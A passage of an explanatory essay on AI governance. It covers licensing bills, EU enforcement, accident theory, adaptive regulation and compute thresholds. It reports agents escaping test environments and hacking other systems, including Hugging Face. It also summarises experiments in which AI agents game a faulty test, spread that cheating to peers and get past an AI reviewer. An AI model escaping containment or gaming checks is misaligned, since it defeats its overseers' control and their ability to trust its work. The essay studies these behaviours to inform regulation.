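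The bill also borrows aviation's idea that some changes require a new assessment. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature or the release of its parameters. This would cover some changes that don't alter the parameters, perhaps including the addition of memory. But an update like the one to GPT-4o changes the model's behaviour rather than its deployment, so on a literal reading the definition might not cover it unless officials treated the result as a new model. The regulator would have 180 days to write more precise criteria.

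#### The MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill comes closest to a type certificate, because developers would need approval to release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Schiff (2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. These monitors would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors.

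The SAFE AI Act goes further. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release, so the bill covers the stage at which the Medicare breach occurred. The regulator could also require specified levels of human oversight and limit how fast capabilities grow. Aviation has no real equivalent to the limit on growth. Celeste Maloy, one of the sponsors, said that companies should show "they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This puts the burden of proof on companies, as in aviation. Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after enactment, but emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once.

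#### The White House accord

The White House has relied on voluntary commitments, which six companies signed in September 2026. A federal task force has told the companies to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls would follow by the end of January 2027, so the auditors will start before those standards exist. In an earlier letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups objected that voluntary transparency extends only as far as the companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits. The accord includes outside examiners, an important element of safety-critical regulation, but has no legal power behind it.

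#### The European Commission's powers

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", test for them and report serious incidents, but they do not need permission to release a model. Under the voluntary code of practice for such models, a company sends the Commission a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what would make that justification fail. The report is close to a safety case, though the company does not have to wait for the Commission to agree with it.

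Lawyers disagree about whether these duties cover testing before release. The question became urgent when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act also requires providers to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. A test from which an agent escapes is hard to classify, because the developer intended it to be closed but the agent attacked a real system. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem because a reactor's operator needs permission before loading fuel, not only before selling electricity.

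### Whether licences would protect incumbents

Critics of licensing doubt the motives of some of its supporters. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company now backs required outside reviews. A large company can benefit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals proportionately more. A $50 million approval would take 0.5% of a $10 billion development budget and 25% of a $200 million one.

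Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), add that concentration can be dangerous. If thousands of products depend on two or three licensed models, a weakness in one model affects every product that depends on it at once. Nuclear regulators worry about this common-cause problem when several reactors use the same AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that licensing could keep powerful models out of dangerous hands for long, because training costs fall.

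People who warn that regulation can slow progress usually point to the nuclear industry. The NRC opened in 1975, and no reactor whose licensing began there entered commercial operation until 2023. The regulator was not the only cause. Electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates rose, and companies were cancelling orders before the accident at Three Mile Island. Still, slow approval can lead to deaths if it delays something safer than what people already use. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more broadly for legal restraint, with regulatory capture as one of its reasons, and concludes that the law "must not chase" technology, however fast it moves.

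A regulator can reduce the burden on newcomers by exempting them, as the FRONTIER Act does with its spending thresholds. Frontier development is also expensive enough to favour large companies even without regulation. Speed is a harder problem. The FAA typically takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft, and an AI developer would replace its model many times while waiting that long. If the regulator had to answer within a few weeks, it could check the developer's tests and perhaps repeat some of them, but it could not gather evidence comparable to that behind a type certificate. Advocates of licensing should admit that a fast licence would provide much weaker assurance than the comparison with aviation suggests. Fast licensing could still stop a release that the developer's own evidence showed to be dangerous.

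### Borrowed vocabulary

Some safety engineers have nearly the opposite complaint, that AI developers have adopted their profession's terms without its practices. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who has worked on nuclear safety systems, argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that AI researchers often use "safety" to mean that a model does what its developers intend. In engineering, safety means that a system does not harm people in the setting where it operates. A system can do exactly what its designers intended and still cause harm, as MCAS did before Boeing understood the consequences. Khlaaf proposed that developers define an operating domain for each use and assess hazards within it.

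In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West contend that AI companies have replaced established safety thresholds with weaker ones of their own, and that governments have accepted this because they fear losing a race. The criticism fits much of current practice. Companies' safety levels depend on what a model can do and govern safeguards such as filters and security, whereas DO-178C's levels for aviation software govern how rigorously people build and check the software. Companies also publish thresholds without stating an acceptable probability of harm. Some call a collection of test results a safety case even though no argument connects the results to a claim.

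Developers can fairly reply that the traditional methods do not cover all their problems. Conventional hazard analysis offers little help with a system that might recognise a test, or with millions of strangers looking for a way round its safeguards, and people have to adapt old terms before they invent better ones. The control safety case is a serious attempt to do so, though it is presented as a sketch. Khlaaf's remedy would also exclude general-purpose models from most safety-critical work, since their developers cannot declare a domain for them. That is probably the right result for reactors and aircraft today, but it does not affect ordinary chatbots, which people can ask about chest pain without a safety regulator's approval.

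One way to tell whether a company has adopted the safety practices of these industries, and not just their vocabulary, is to find out who can stop a release. At level A, DO-178C requires independent checks for many of its objectives, and an applicant that hasn't met an objective can't get approval until it satisfies the certification authority. The OpenAI testers who thought the new GPT-4o felt wrong could only report their impression, and the managers who wanted to release it decided whether to do so.

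## What research on complex adaptive systems adds

A regulator with the power to stop a release usually examines one product at a time, but products that are safe separately can produce bad results together. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon let programs set their prices for the same biology book. One program charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, to be slightly cheaper. The other charged about 1.27 times its rival's price, perhaps because its owner planned to buy the rival's copy and resell it. Each round of changes multiplied both prices by about 1.27. At that rate, a price of $100 passes $23 million after 52 rounds, and the book did reach that price before anyone intervened.

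Both programs followed their rules correctly. Testing either one against a fixed price would have revealed nothing wrong, because the fault was in the feedback loop between them. Such loops are typical of complex adaptive systems, in which many parts change their behaviour in response to one another. The most useful research on these systems for a safety regulator comes from the study of accidents.

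### How small failures combine

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed "normal accident theory" from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* attributes the accident to four failures, each of which the operators could easily have handled by itself. The main pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. Valves on the backup supply were closed when they should have been open. A relief valve on the reactor stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room led the operators to believe the relief valve was shut, although the light showed only that the control system had sent the command to close it.

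Pockets of steam then made the instruments wrongly indicate that the reactor had plenty of water. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, as they had learned in training, and more than half the core melted. All of it might have melted if a newcomer to the control room had not understood the problem about two hours into the accident.

Perrow attributes such accidents to two properties. In a system with interactive complexity, parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators do not expect. In a tightly coupled system, processes are fast and have little slack, so one failure causes the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow considers systems with both properties the most dangerous:

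| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly predictable interactions** | Assembly line | Dam |
| **Unexpected interactions** | University | Nuclear plant |

Approving each part separately is not enough, because parts can fail in combination. A plant with 1,000 parts has 1,000 possible single failures, which engineers can examine one by one, but it has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 41 billion sets of four. Engineers have to decide which parts could plausibly affect each other and ignore the other combinations, and in a complex system they will sometimes decide wrongly.

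Perrow recommends loosening the connections in dangerous systems, moving them away from cities, making their owners pay for accidents, and abandoning some of them. But his theory explains fewer disasters than its fame suggests. He concedes that Bhopal, Chernobyl, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were not the kind of accident it describes, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. And when many computers failed at the start of 2000, the failures stayed isolated.

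Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call Perrow too pessimistic. They agree that extra safety devices can add complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. But designers can instead remove a hazard, simplify the system or separate its parts. They can also limit the harm without predicting every cause, as a ship carries lifeboats for any kind of sinking.

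This reply is convincing for systems that somebody designs as a whole. It is harder to apply when thousands of companies connect AI agents to one another's software, because no single designer can simplify the result.

### How safe systems drift

Perrow's theory concerns failures that interact within hours or minutes. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen was more interested in how an organisation becomes unsafe over years. His *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) argues that workers have some freedom in how they do their jobs. Managers push them to save money, and the workers naturally look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move everyday practice towards the limit of safe operation.

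Several layers of protection can hide this movement. Suppose a company has three independent checks, each of which misses one dangerous situation in 100. All three will miss the same situation one time in a million. If busy staff gradually become careless and each check misses one in ten, all three will miss one in 1,000. With one dangerous situation a week, the average wait for an accident falls from about 19,000 years to 19. The company still has a 59% chance of having no accident in the next ten years, and its managers may take ten years without an accident as proof that the shortcuts are safe.

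Rasmussen's main case is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sailed with its bow doors open and capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the bridge had no light to show the captain whether they were shut. Rasmussen traces other causes to decisions in separate departments and companies. Managers had moved the ship to a port whose berth did not suit it, schedules were tight, and practices for loading trucks and passengers reduced its stability. Each person was trying to do a normal job efficiently, and none could see how the decisions combined.

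Increasing the safety margin may not stop the drift, because people adapt to the larger margin. Drivers whose cars have better brakes, for example, may drive faster. Rasmussen recommends showing people where the limit is and letting them practise recovering near it. A company that uses AI agents could apply this to the staff who approve the agents' actions. It could mix a few harmful test requests with the real ones and track the share of test requests that staff reject. If that share fell from 95% to 60%, the company would detect the drift without waiting for an accident.

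Without such a measurement, the theory is easy to apply only after an accident, when almost any organisation can seem to have drifted into it. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. Because the simulation is based on Rasmussen's account, it shows that the account is consistent, but not how often real organisations behave this way.

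### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, goes further and argues that an accident can happen without any part failing. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft in 1999. Investigators concluded that its legs had probably jolted as they unfolded, and that its sensors had registered the jolt as a touchdown. The software then shut off the engine about 40 metres above the ground. The legs, sensors and software had all worked as designed. Leveson told the trade magazine Control that such accidents are becoming more common, and that engineers should treat safety as a problem of control.

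Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* bases this approach on systems theory. Engineers diagram the people and machines that control a process, the commands they give and the information they get back. They then look for commands that could cause harm if a controller gave them at the wrong time, for too long or not at all.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to install software updates, which require it to restart computers:

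```
             Hospital management
 update policy |           ^ monthly count of updates
               v           |
               IT supervisor
 approve, stop |           ^ list of computers
               v           |
                 AI agent
       restart |           ^ "busy" or "idle"
               v           |
             Hospital computers
```

Each command could contribute to harm because of a gap in the information coming back:

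| Command | How it could cause harm | Gap in the information |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | The agent restarts a computer that is displaying a patient's heart rate | "Idle" means only that nobody has typed for ten minutes |
| Approve | The supervisor approves a list that includes this computer | The list gives the computers' names but not their uses |
| Stop | The supervisor stops the agent too late | The agent restarts 200 computers in a minute, and the supervisor needs five minutes to notice a problem |
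| Update policy | Management keeps the old policy after connecting bedside equipment | The monthly count leaves out interruptions to care |

The agent could pass every test of its ability to install updates and still endanger a patient. A more capable agent might ask what the computer was for, but the hospital should not depend on that. Rasmussen wrote that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel," so the hospital can mark computers as busy whenever a patient is connected. It can also make the agent restart computers five at a time, with a ten-minute wait between groups, so that a late stop would affect five computers instead of 200.

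This method gives engineers specific changes to make, which most complexity research does not. But it does not give a probability of failure, so it cannot show that a system meets a numerical safety goal. Engineers also have to know whom to include in the diagram, which they can find out for one hospital but not for every use of a general-purpose model.

### How much variety a controller needs

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, an early theorist of control systems, published a mathematical limit on control in 1956. Suppose a system can suffer D different disturbances and its controller has R different responses. If any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, then:

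number of possible outcomes ≥ D/R

With three responses to 12 disturbances, a controller cannot reduce the outcomes to fewer than four. If only one of those outcomes is acceptable, it will sometimes fail however well it chooses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, because a controller's responses must be at least as varied as the disturbances it must counter.

The X-15's adaptive controller had too little variety in this sense. It could only raise or lower the gain, so it could not ignore a false signal caused by electrical noise.

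Designers can give a controller more responses or reduce the disturbances it has to handle. A mechanical stop on a coolant valve reduces the disturbances, since it keeps the valve out of every dangerous position that a model might choose. A regulator that can only approve or ban an AI model may need milder responses, such as restricting one tool or one group of customers, to deal with a fault that doesn't justify a ban.

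One response can be enough for many disturbances if it leads to the same safe outcome in each case. A reactor protection system, for example, drops the control rods whether the trouble began with a pump, a valve or an operator. The law therefore doesn't rule out regulating something as varied as a language model. The inequality is true, but to apply it to a chatbot, a regulator would have to count the disturbances that need different responses, and nobody knows how to do that.

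### Organisations that run safely for years

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, began studying organisations that did dangerous work at high speed for long periods with few disasters. They called these high-reliability organisations and replied to Perrow with examples such as American air traffic control and the Navy's aircraft carriers.

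The researchers attributed this to four habits. People agreed that safety and performance were both important, and they learned from small mistakes. They kept backups for equipment and staff. They combined central rules with local authority, which Perrow had thought nearly impossible. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even a junior sailor who sees something on the deck can stop a landing.

Dulac and colleagues object that Roberts's definition of a high-reliability organisation is too loose. It covers any organisation that could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times but did not. An organisation that could fail at any second has 86,400 opportunities a day, so it could have a disaster every day and still qualify. Accident rates would be a better measure.

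Their other objection is that these organisations are not the kind Perrow warned about. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors, so they have time to correct a mistake. La Porte and a co-author wrote that people in high-reliability organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". NASA's space shuttle, by contrast, flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems and had just over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it.

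The research still supports an important point against Perrow, that people can make a dangerous activity safer by loosening its connections and learning how it works. But if every safe organisation is judged afterwards to have been simple or loosely coupled, no safe record could count against Perrow's theory. To avoid this circularity, researchers would have to grade the complexity and coupling of many systems before looking at their accident records. Perrow cites one such study, of chemical plants, which supported his theory.

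AI developers can let junior staff stop an operation, as aircraft carrier crews do. But they cannot yet match those crews' technical knowledge of their equipment, because a carrier's equipment changes slowly, while an AI company may replace its main model several times a year.

### Recommendations for governing AI

*Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) applies these ideas to AI most directly and focuses on three patterns. The first is the feedback loop. For example, a program that predicts house prices may influence the prices it later learns from. The second is emergence, in which a larger model gains an ability its developers did not predict. The third is the cascade, in which one failure spreads through connected systems. If AI controlled the water supply that cools a data centre, a fault in the AI could shut down computers that other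 services depend on.

Some researchers who study complex adaptive systems criticise the EU AI Act for defining "systemic risk" mainly as large-scale harm that people can reasonably foresee. By that definition, a single large explosion is as systemic as a small fault that spreads through a thousand companies, although only the fault requires an analysis of how the companies are connected.

Kolt and colleagues want regulators to intervene early and at scale, revise their rules as conditions change, and act on less evidence when a risk could spread. A regulator might tighten a standard after the interim results of a safety test instead of waiting for the final report. They argue for this because harm can multiply during a delay, while the cost of a precaution only adds up. If a flaw affects 100 companies and the number doubles each day, it will affect 102,400 after ten days, while a safeguard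 that costs $1 million a day will have cost $10 million.

The calculation also depends on how likely the cascade is. If it would cause $1 billion in damage, spending $10 million to prevent it makes sense only if its probability is above 1%. Complexity research gives a reason to expect a larger loss but doesn't estimate that probability. Kolt and colleagues leave the thresholds to future work. Their most usable suggestion is to give more weight to systems with many connections, because a regulator can at least begin to count them.

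In *Responsible governance of generative AI*, Janssen (2025) treats generative AI within an organisation as a system of people, policies, data and software that change together. This makes sense even for a frozen model, because staff find new uses for it and give it new documents. For example, a ministry might use AI to draft a policy paper, file the paper with its other records and later give it to the model as background for another. An invented fact in the first paper could then look as if it came from an official source.

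Janssen advises reducing complexity before adding controls, and gives seven principles. The most specific, keeping track of where data came from, would let the ministry separate AI drafts from checked records. Others, such as starting from public values and learning from mistakes, leave the organisation to work out almost everything itself. Janssen also lists dozens of measures, from ethics committees to outside audits, but gives little help in choosing among them.

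Janssen's principle of joint accountability is more doubtful. The developer, supplier and user would share responsibility for the result. This reflects the fact that each controls only part of the system, but it could also let each blame the others. Janssen sees some of this danger and suggests making a named person responsible for defending each public value, with the power to say no. In aviation, the holder of the type certificate remains responsible for the design, whatever its suppliers did. Giving one named company a clear duty is usually a better starting point, and the others can have additional duties.

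In *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues propose global institutions. A global observatory would record incidents, assess risks and identify points at which governments should act. Rival countries would have permanent hotlines. Governments would pay for public AI research on the scale of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, partly to reduce the power of a few companies. Developers would face three layers of accountability: disclosure, voluntary standards and legal liability.

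These institutions are fairly concrete, but the case for most of them does not depend on complexity theory. Governments set up hotlines during the Cold War because they feared misunderstandings, and economists have long argued that liability encourages companies to make safer products. LaForge and colleagues themselves ask whether complexity thinking can lead to specific tools. They hope to find points where a small intervention would move the world from a harmful pattern to a better one. They cite the Bretton Woods economic system as a past example, but give no way to recognise such a point in advance.

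### Cheating that spreads between agents

Until recently, most of this work on AI relied on analogies with accidents, epidemics or power cuts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested the central idea in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents in total, counting each agent once for every round it took part in.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited writing code to satisfy particular tests, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test required, instead of failing the test or reporting it. Most experiments used a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 called Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

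Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 always behaved honestly, leaving 191 free to choose. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

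Contagion does not explain all of this cheating. About 21 of the 191 agents (11%) cheated early, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the early cheats were not copies of the planted one. Seeing honest neighbours fail may have encouraged some agents to cheat. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty. The problem mattered too, since every agent followed the rule on a second problem. A problem that tempts many agents will produce both more cheats and more cheating neighbours, which can make the spread look stronger than it is.

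Vaid's smaller experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect because they changed only what an agent saw. Adding one accepted cheat to the record of teammates' work raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Luna's starting rate was high because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, which alone led many agents to cheat without an example to copy.

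Checking each agent's work did not stop the cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, so an inspector who assessed only the reviewer would have rated it highly. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it then cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

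The results show that a model's behaviour when it works alone can be a poor guide to its behaviour in a group. A regulator can still learn something from testing one agent. In many of the experiments, Vaid gave a single agent a prepared record containing a cheat, and this was enough to reveal its tendency to copy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Changing the agents can therefore change how the group behaves, though one model's good behaviour on one type of problem is limited evidence.

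Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a group of agents whose bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

### Predictions that a regulator could use

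The theory of complex adaptive systems is useful to a regulator when it predicts how a specific change to the connections between a system's parts will alter the result. Calling AI a complex adaptive system does not by itself help the regulator decide whether to approve anything. The term "emergence", for example, describes an ability that nobody predicted, but using it does not help anyone predict the next one.

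The mathematics of epidemics offers such a prediction. Suppose each cheating agent causes, on average, R others to cheat in the next round. If R is 0.9, one cheat leads to an average total of about ten, counting the original, before the spread dies out. If R is 1.1, the average total after 50 rounds is about 1,280, provided the network is large enough. A modest change in how many teammates' files each agent can read could therefore determine whether a fault stays small. A safety test on one agent cannot measure R, because R depends on the network as well as the model.

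Vaid's networks do not test this prediction, because every agent had the same number of neighbours. Cheating reached 26% of agents in networks where an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other and 34% in networks with random links, but the experiment was too small to detect such a difference reliably. A developer could repeat it with two, six and 20 neighbours per agent and measure how far a planted cheat spreads. If the number of neighbours made a large difference, a regulator could limit shared access and require a new group test before a company exceeded the limit.

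## Writing rules that are revised as evidence arrives

A regulator that limits how many AI agents may read one another's work will probably set its first limit too high or too low. Adaptive regulation allows for such mistakes by writing a review schedule into the rule and having somebody collect evidence before each review. The idea comes from ecologists, who had to manage fish and game populations that they could not predict.

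### Policy as an experiment

The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling and colleagues set out "adaptive management" in a 1978 book, and the fisheries scientist Carl Walters gave it a mathematical form in 1986. Managers predict what a policy will do, carry it out, monitor the result, compare it with the prediction and revise the policy. They have to write the prediction down before they carry out the policy, because otherwise they could explain away any result.

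Since 1995, the US Fish and Wildlife Service has set duck-hunting seasons using several models, and it adjusts its confidence in each after a yearly count. It uses several because biologists disagreed about whether hunting adds to the number of mallards that die each year or mostly kills birds that would have died anyway.

Suppose there are only two models, and managers trust both equally. After a long hunting season, the first predicts 8 million mallards and the second 9 million, with a typical error of half a million. The count is 8.2 million, so the first model is off by 0.4 typical errors and the second by 1.6. Halving the squares of these gives 0.08 and 1.28, and the managers' confidence in the first model becomes:

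e^(−0.08) / [e^(−0.08) + e^(−1.28)] = 77%

If the first model is the one in which hunting reduces the population, they might shorten the next season. Walters also recommended choosing some policies partly to learn from their results, such as fishing one reef heavily while closing a similar one. This produces evidence faster, but the people who fish the closed reef lose their catch there.

### Conditions for governing a changing system

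Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, extended the idea from managers to institutions. They compare governance to a race, because technology changes and people find ways round the rules, so the rules have to evolve too. They list five conditions that make this easier, and general-purpose AI meets few of them:

| Governance is easier when | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|
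| People can monitor the resource and its use cheaply | Developers know how they trained a model, but outsiders often have to estimate |
| Technology, user numbers and the economy change at a moderate pace | Developers replace their main models several times a year |
| The people involved meet often and can build trust | The main developers are commercial rivals, some of them in rival countries |
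| Outsiders are cheap to exclude | Training a leading model is expensive, but anyone can download published parameters |
| Users support monitoring and enforcement | Some companies ask for rules, and others oppose them |

Canada's northern cod fishery shows why the first condition matters. In the 1980s, officials set generous catch limits because scientists estimated that the stock was recovering. The scientists relied on catches by offshore boats and treated several populations as one. Inshore fishers, who were catching ever smaller fish, doubted the estimates. The fishery collapsed, and Canada banned cod fishing. Regular revision did not help while officials used the wrong measurements.

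### How rarely anyone completes the cycle

Ecologists have a poor record of practising adaptive management. In 1997 Walters reviewed 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts. Seven had led to large experiments, and only two of those had a sound statistical design. In 2013 Martin Westgate and two colleagues searched 1,336 articles on the subject and found 61 about projects described as adaptive management. There were 54 such projects, and only 13 met the basic criteria and had published monitoring data. Some managers may have completed the cycle without publishing anything, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Monitoring is expensive, and an official who proposes an experiment has to admit not knowing the answer.

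Safety regulators have done little better. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) examined 32 American initiatives to review existing rules, most of them in health, safety and the environment. Five counted as planned adaptation because they had both a prior commitment to re-examine the policy and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review.

More than half of the 32 initiatives failed an earlier check, which required that the initiative had happened and had changed substantive rules. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone had kept these promises. Some of the other programmes changed rules without studying their effects. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules but, as far as its staff knew, did not use them to adjust any.

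The five successes covered air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal nutrition. Outsiders had usually imposed the arrangement. Congress, for example, ordered the air pollution reviews. McCray and colleagues suggest that agencies resist such arrangements because a rule is harder to enforce if people expect it to change, officials dislike appearing to reverse themselves, and re-examining old rules uses up money they need for new ones. Regulated companies may also prefer a bad rule that stays the same to a better one that disrupts their plans.

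### How soot became fine particles

The air pollution programme is the most complete of the five. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of six pollutants, and since 1980 the law has required it to review each limit every five years. Its first limit for soot and dust, set in 1971, covered the total weight of particles in the air. In 1987 the EPA replaced this with a limit on particles less than 10 micrometres across, because studies had shown that small particles did more harm.

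The next review was due in 1992. The EPA missed the date, the American Lung Association sued, and a court ordered the agency to finish the review. Meanwhile, researchers who had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities reported in 1993 that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, and that fine particles were strongly associated with the difference. EPA staff summarised this and other research, and an outside committee of scientists checked the summary before policy officials considered what the limit should be. In July 1997 the EPA set its first limit for particles under 2.5 micrometres, at a yearly average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Industry groups challenged the limit in court, and in 2001 the Supreme Court largely upheld the EPA's authority to set it.

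The EPA changed what it measured as well as the limit. A particle 10 micrometres across weighs as much as 64 particles of 2.5 micrometres, so a city could cut the total weight by removing coarse dust while leaving the fine particles in the air. Tightening the 1971 limit on total weight would have been a poor way to reduce the fine particles.

Scheduled reviews also encourage people to produce evidence. Congress funded ten years of research on particles for the coming reviews, whereas few people will pay to study a question that the regulator has closed. But a schedule doesn't end political disputes over the limit. The EPA tightened the yearly limit to 9 micrograms per cubic meter in 2024, and the following year, under a new administration, it asked a court to cancel that decision.

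### Four design choices

Anyone writing an adaptive rule first has to decide what to measure. The cod and particle cases both suggest measuring more than one thing and asking people close to the problem whether the figures match what they see.

Regulators must next decide what triggers a review. A fixed date is simple, but officials can miss it, and much may happen between reviews. An accident gets attention but comes after the harm. California relied on something like an accident trigger in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in its 2025 AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The same incident was reportable under the EU AI Act (Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*).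 In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), and in November the state published its next steps towards mandatory safety standards. McCray and colleagues call this kind of revision "reality bites back". A better trigger would be a warning sign chosen in advance, such as any escape from a test environment, whether or not it does damage.

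Somebody also needs the authority to change the rule quickly. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, scientists assess the evidence at least every four years. Member countries can then speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries. The decision binds every member without a new round of ratification, though adding a new chemical needs a full amendment. The members agreed in 1987 to halve production of the main chemicals, in 1990 to end it by 2000, and in 1992 to move the deadline for developed countries up to 1996. Dietz and colleagues report that concentrations of these chemicals had been rising faster than carbon dioxide before the treaty and later levelled off. The treaty is the best evidence that an adaptive regime can work on a large problem, although it helped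 that a few companies made most of the chemicals and were developing substitutes.

In all five American programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. This makes it harder for officials to adjust the science to suit the decision they want.

The last choice is what to keep fixed when the rules are revised. Since 1970, American law has required air quality limits to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, though the pollutants covered and the numerical limits have changed. The equivalent in aviation would be to keep the safety goal and revise the means of compliance. If the goal is as easy to change as the method, a regulator under pressure may lower it.

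### Compute thresholds as a test case

A law on advanced AI has to specify which models it covers. Many laws and bills use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's 2025 law sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, as does the July text of the FRONTIER Act, and the EU AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 carries systemic risk. Developers can estimate training compute before they start training, and it is harder to manipulate than a test score. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using a compute threshold as a first filter to select models for closer examination, and recommends that regulators update it and combine it with other measures.

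On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post, cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes the later stages of training (backslashN, 2026). Counting those stages would therefore not put the models above 10^26 operations.

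#### Why one number goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. The 10^26 threshold entered American policy in an executive order of October 2023, since revoked. If the sixfold rate held throughout, the operations needed for an ability that took 10^26 at the start would fall like this:

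| Years later | Operations needed | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 17% |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3% |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 0.5% |

Such a model would fall below even the EU's threshold after about 15 months, which is an argument for lowering the threshold. But computing also becomes cheaper and developers spend more on it, so more models exceed any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that regulators must either cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would leave more of the efficient models below the threshold.

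Regulators could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning find that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would capture 14 to 16 models a year. This would keep the number of covered models stable, but the rule would still miss a leading model trained with a twentieth of the largest run's compute.

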